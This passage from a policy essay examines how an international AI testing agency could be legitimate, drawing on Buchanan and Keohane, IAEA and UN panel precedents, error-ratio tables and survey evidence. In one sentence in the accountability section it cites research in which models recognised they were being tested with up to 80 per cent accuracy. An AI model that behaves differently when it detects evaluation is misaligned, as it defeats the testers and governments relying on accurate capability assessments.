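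The chemical convention's combination of a list and a broad ban would still suit AI better than either alone. Numerical limits that experts revise could cover routine cases. If a model fell below every limit but alarmed the testers, a broad clause could let the agency hold it for, say, 60 days while governments voted. Governments would have to make the value judgement themselves by a deadline, unlike the IAEA's Board, which waited fifteen months after its June 2025 finding against Iran before reporting it to the Security Council. The treaty would need to specify what happens if the 60 days run out without a decision. Governments often fail to agree, so their choice of default would settle many cases, favouring developers if models are released and the cautious if they are held.

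## What could justify an agency that is not fully neutral?

However carefully governments draft an AI treaty, the agency's staff will make some value judgements, for example when they replace a leaked test or decide which attacker to simulate. Making those judgements isn't necessarily an abuse of power. Judges and central bankers routinely make contested choices, and people who dislike a ruling or an interest rate usually accept that the court or the bank had the right to decide it.

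Buchanan and Keohane (2006), a philosopher and a political scientist, asked in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* when an international institution has a right to rule. They distinguish having this right from being widely believed to have it, so establishing the right takes an argument, not a survey of opinion. Their argument does not require an institution to be neutral, or even fully just. Governments that disagree deeply about justice still need institutions they can all support, and they would get none if each held out for its own ideal.

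They reject three simpler tests. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no authority to hand on. Counting only democracies helps, but a weak democracy often can't afford to stay out of an institution such as the World Trade Organization, and voters have little influence over officials at the far end of a long chain of delegation. Democracy on a world scale would need a global political community, which does not exist. Their own standard combines several conditions:

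- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights keep consenting to the institution.
- The institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- It follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it professes.
- Outsiders can get the information they need to judge it, and can challenge its goals as well as its performance.

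An institution that falls short on one condition may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough and it can correct itself.

### An AI agency under these conditions

Consent has to be ongoing, so signing a treaty once would not be enough. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might reaffirm the treaty periodically. For an AI agency, renewal every five years would let governments reconsider limits written for very different models, but it would also give the United States a regular occasion to leave. Consent also has to be reasonably voluntary. A small democracy that signed only to keep importing advanced chips, as it might under Belfield's plan, would have had little choice.

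The agency would probably meet the condition on injustice, which covers only the least controversial rights, such as physical security and subsistence. It would fail if it knowingly kept passing the locations of data centres to a government that bombed them. Critics might also call the agency unjust for ignoring job losses. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution must take on a problem because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Their warning supports giving the agency a narrow remit.

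Buchanan and Keohane's account does not require China's consent, because only the consent of democracies counts. But China matters a great deal to the benefit condition. The British and American institutes already test models together, so a new agency would mainly add results that Beijing and Washington both believe, and it would add much less without China. Judging the benefit also requires a view on how many delayed medicines a prevented attack is worth. The same problem arises for any claim to authority based on expertise and good results. Buchanan and Keohane do not solve it, but they expect informed public argument to narrow the disagreement.

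Buchanan and Keohane illustrate the integrity condition with, among other examples, Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund (IMF) relaxed enforcement of its lending standards for countries with powerful patrons. An AI agency would have the same defect if it excused an American model for a score that held up an Indian one. An agency could also fail less obviously, by claiming that it only takes measurements while its staff decide how much risk is too much. Buchanan and Keohane don't discuss that case, but by their criterion the claim to neutrality would itself count against the agency.

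Accountability is harder to judge because an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank has long been accountable to its biggest donors, which does little for the people its rules affect. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want institutions to justify their most consequential policies in public and give critics time to respond. They suggest borrowing from domestic law, which often requires a regulator to publish a draft rule and invite comments before adopting it. An AI agency could easily do this with a proposed threshold for AI help with viruses.

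Letting outsiders check the tests would be harder. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, which leads buyers to assume the worst. An AI agency would sometimes have a good reason to refuse outside checks, since its weapons tests would be sensitive. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds that disclosure may not be enough with the most capable models. Rost rates the IAEA's accountability as strong because inspectors measure physical things and don't need to match the capabilities of what they inspect. AI testers lack this advantage, and Rost cites research in which models recognised that they were being tested with up to 80 per cent accuracy. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but an outside reviewer with every test log could still be wrong about what a model can do.

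### Stating the judgements openly

If staff can't avoid a judgement, they can state it in a form that lets others replace it. The nuclear test ban organisation already does something similar when it screens earthquakes by a government's own criteria. An AI agency could publish the point at which its verdict would change. If the probability of serious help to an attacker is p, restriction makes sense for anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than (1 − p) / p times as bad as a false alarm. On the rough probabilities derived from the trial by Hong and colleagues, that gives:

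| What counts as serious help on a typical task | Probability | Restrict if a missed danger is at least this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | 85% | 0.2 |
| Success at least 1.5 times as likely | 41% | 1.4 |
| Success at least twice as likely | 13% | 6.7 |
| Success at least three times as likely | 1% | 99 |

Suppose the agency states that it worries about a doubling and treats a missed danger as 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and so restricts the models. A government that prefers a ratio of 4 can see that it would not have restricted them, and that it disagrees with the agency's ratio rather than with the laboratory's findings. Stating these choices openly keeps a disagreement about values from turning into distrust of the data.

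But a table like this covers only the choices that somebody noticed. It leaves out the selection of tasks, the four hours of training the novices received and the assumed shape of the uncertainty. Publication also does little for a ministry with nobody who can redo the analysis. Buchanan and Keohane argue more generally that information must be affordable, intelligible and in the hands of people who want to use it. They count on outside groups to do much of this work, so an AI agency might have to pay for independent analysts in countries that have none.

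Openness can also make bargaining harder. Buchanan and Keohane cite David Stasavage's argument that negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture, which makes talks more likely to fail. Governments could reasonably settle on a ratio in private, as long as they then published it with their reasons.

### Seats, votes and citizens

Another remedy is to give a say to the people an error would harm. A country with no leading AI company could suffer an attack that a foreign model made possible, or lose a medical tool that an agency held back. But a government with a seat can vote on facts as well as values, as members of the IAEA's Board do when they decide whether a country has broken its agreement.

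Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to limit that danger while the UN was still designing its panel. They say their plan balances rigour, which calls for independent scientists, with legitimacy, which calls for governments to feel that the report is partly theirs. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft a yearly report. A council of 40 member states, with three or four seats for each region and a norm of including the leading AI countries, would then review it. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, and any state could add a dissenting footnote.

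These rules would protect the experts better from a single powerful government than from a large bloc. Altering a sentence would take 27 states, so one government could not strike out a passage it disliked, as one can when the climate panel's summaries need consensus, though its objection would still be published. But 27 states could rewrite an accurate finding, and 14 could block the final report, which would need two-thirds approval.

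Morse and colleagues would bar people with current ties to industry or government from the main committee, even though this excludes industry staff, who know the newest systems best. As a compromise, they would admit up to three people with such ties to each working group.

The proposal is less convincing on values. According to the proposal, the UN's draft calls for work that is technocratic and not "value-laden", but the proposal also asks one working group to agree on a definition of risk and suggest possible thresholds, and any threshold involves value judgements. Under the proposal's rule that reports should include "all credible positions", the group could publish several thresholds with the reasoning for each instead of choosing one, but someone would still have to decide which positions were credible.

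The UN left out the council of states, which kept governments away from the wording but did not end the argument about independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report left unresolved how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

Panels of citizens could advise the agency on values directly, rather than through governments. In 2002, the British body now called NICE, which judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. Its economists could estimate how much a drug would improve health for the money spent, while the council advised on questions such as whether a patient's age should matter. A similar panel could hear evidence about AI and suggest how much worse a missed danger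 is than a false alarm.

A worldwide panel would be harder to assemble. If organisers drew 100 people at random from the world's population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. The US government would be very unlikely to accept such a panel's decisions as binding, and some members might not feel free to contradict their governments. The panel's answer would still be useful as advice, because no member state would have written it.

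### More than one tester

Governments could also keep several testing bodies and let everyone see where they disagree. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for this approach in scientific assessments of AI. Several assessments should complement one another because no single one can be inclusive, fast and rigorous at once. A broad membership slows the work, and relying strictly on peer-reviewed research excludes the latest information, which companies hold.

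The case is even stronger for model testing, because agreement between rivals is good evidence. If American and Chinese laboratories both found that a model could help novices make a virus, few governments would suspect a plot. If the laboratories disagreed, outsiders could compare their tests, as they can with the conflicting American and Chinese figures on how far DeepSeek's model lagged.

Somebody still has to decide what to do when the laboratories reach different results. Suppose three laboratories each catch 80 per cent of dangerous models, wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless ones, and make their errors independently.

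| Rule for restricting a model | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory finds a danger | 99% | 27% |
| At least two do | 90% | 3% |
| All three do | 51% | 0.1% |

The majority rule makes both kinds of error less often than a single laboratory does, but choosing among the three rules still means deciding again which error is worse. The majority rule's advantage also shrinks if the laboratories share the same tests, since they would then make many of the same mistakes. Companies might take their models to the most lenient laboratory, so the treaty would have to assign the laboratories.

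### What makes people accept international bodies

These remedies might give an agency a stronger right to make its decisions without convincing anyone that it has that right. The best evidence on what convinces people comes from survey experiments. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a 2016 experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read one favourable sentence about the UN or the IMF, such as that it holds its meetings in public, and others read nothing. All then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

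In *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) showed about 2,000 Americans and 2,000 Germans pairs of imaginary organisations that differed in several features at once, and measured confidence in them on a scale from 1 to 9. The table gives the change in average confidence. The 2016 figures compare giving people each sentence with giving them no information. The 2019 figures compare each feature with its opposite or weakest version, such as confidential decisions or a say only for powerful countries.

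| Feature of the organisation | Four countries, 2016 | United States, 2019 | Germany, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for democracy within countries | +0.53 | – | – |
| Efficient decisions | +0.46 | – | – |
| Open decision-making | +0.43 | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| Equal benefits for all countries | +0.38 | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| Solves problems | +0.37 | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| Equal say for countries | +0.26 | – | – |
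| Citizens have a say | – | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| Extensive power over members | – | −0.22 | −0.18 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Moving from the least to the most popular design raised predicted confidence from 4.3 to about 6 in the United States and from 4.2 to 5.9 in Germany. Respondents favoured openness and participation at least as much as effectiveness, so the public does not seem to want effectiveness alone. The findings also suggest that an agency with strong powers would start at a disadvantage.

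For an AI agency, the evidence has a serious gap because neither experiment measured what expertise adds or what happens when an organisation admits to a value judgement. The 2016 experiment included a feature called "technocratic procedure", but the sentence people read was about efficiency and did not mention experts. The effects also depended on the subject. In the 2016 questions about military conflict, only the two democratic features made a detectable difference, and in those about climate change, no feature did.

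Surveys on AI itself find strong support for oversight and less agreement about who should provide it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical regulations. Respondents chose regulations that put safety before innovation 12 percentage points more often. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large, and it was absent in the two countries an agency would most need. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

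In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who did choose, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership. Running AI systems differs from inspecting them, but the answers give little reason to think Americans would reject an international body outright.

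Governments may judge an agency by standards other than neutrality. Liese, Herold and colleagues (2021), in *The heart of bureaucratic power*, surveyed ministry officials in 121 countries about the expert authority of international bureaucracies. The officials' deference depended most on whether they thought a body dealt effectively with global problems, and not on whether they thought it was impartial. This is encouraging for an agency that can't claim perfect neutrality. But the survey covered farming and finance, where a biased report is less threatening than one that could justify sanctions or an air strike.

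### Would candour drive members away?

Defenders of the technical image have a strong objection to this openness. According to Roehrlich, the IAEA needed the myth of a purely technical agency to do its job. If an AI agency announced that it treats a missed danger as 9 times as bad as a false alarm, every parliament could dispute that number, and a government that wanted to refuse inspection would have a respectable excuse.

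Some experimental evidence supports the objection. In two online experiments published in 2017, Kevin Elliott and three colleagues asked about an imaginary scientist who studied bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics. They found preliminary evidence that acknowledging values can lower a scientist's credibility. The effect varied with whether readers shared the scientist's values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against those values. A cautious agency might therefore lose less trust by disclosing its values if it cleared a model than if it restricted one.

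The usual reply is that an agency loses its neutral image once somebody exposes the judgement behind it. Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* supports this indirectly with an experiment on almost 10,000 people in three countries. Criticism changed people's opinion of international organisations more than praise did, and messages from governments and civil society groups had more effect than those from the organisations themselves. An agency caught hiding a judgement would therefore have trouble repairing public opinion with its own statements.

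"Collapses" is probably too strong. In November 2009, somebody released more than a thousand hacked emails from climate scientists at a British university. Several of the scientists had contributed to the climate panel's reports. A British inquiry upheld their honesty but criticised their lack of openness. The panel's opponents used the emails against it for years, but governments kept using its reports and in 2015 asked it for a new one. The IAEA has also survived decades of complaints about double standards. Exposure seems to do the most damage among people who were already suspicious, and for an AI agency those people might include the government of a country it needed to inspect.

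An agency could keep part of the benefit of a technical image by putting its measurements and its rules in separate documents. Inspectors' reports would contain only the measurements. Governments would adopt the ratio and the definitions in a public annex, so that the 9 would be a rule the members had voted for, not the staff's opinion. The best time to publish the annex would be before the first disputed case, when no government yet knows whether the rule will count against its own companies.
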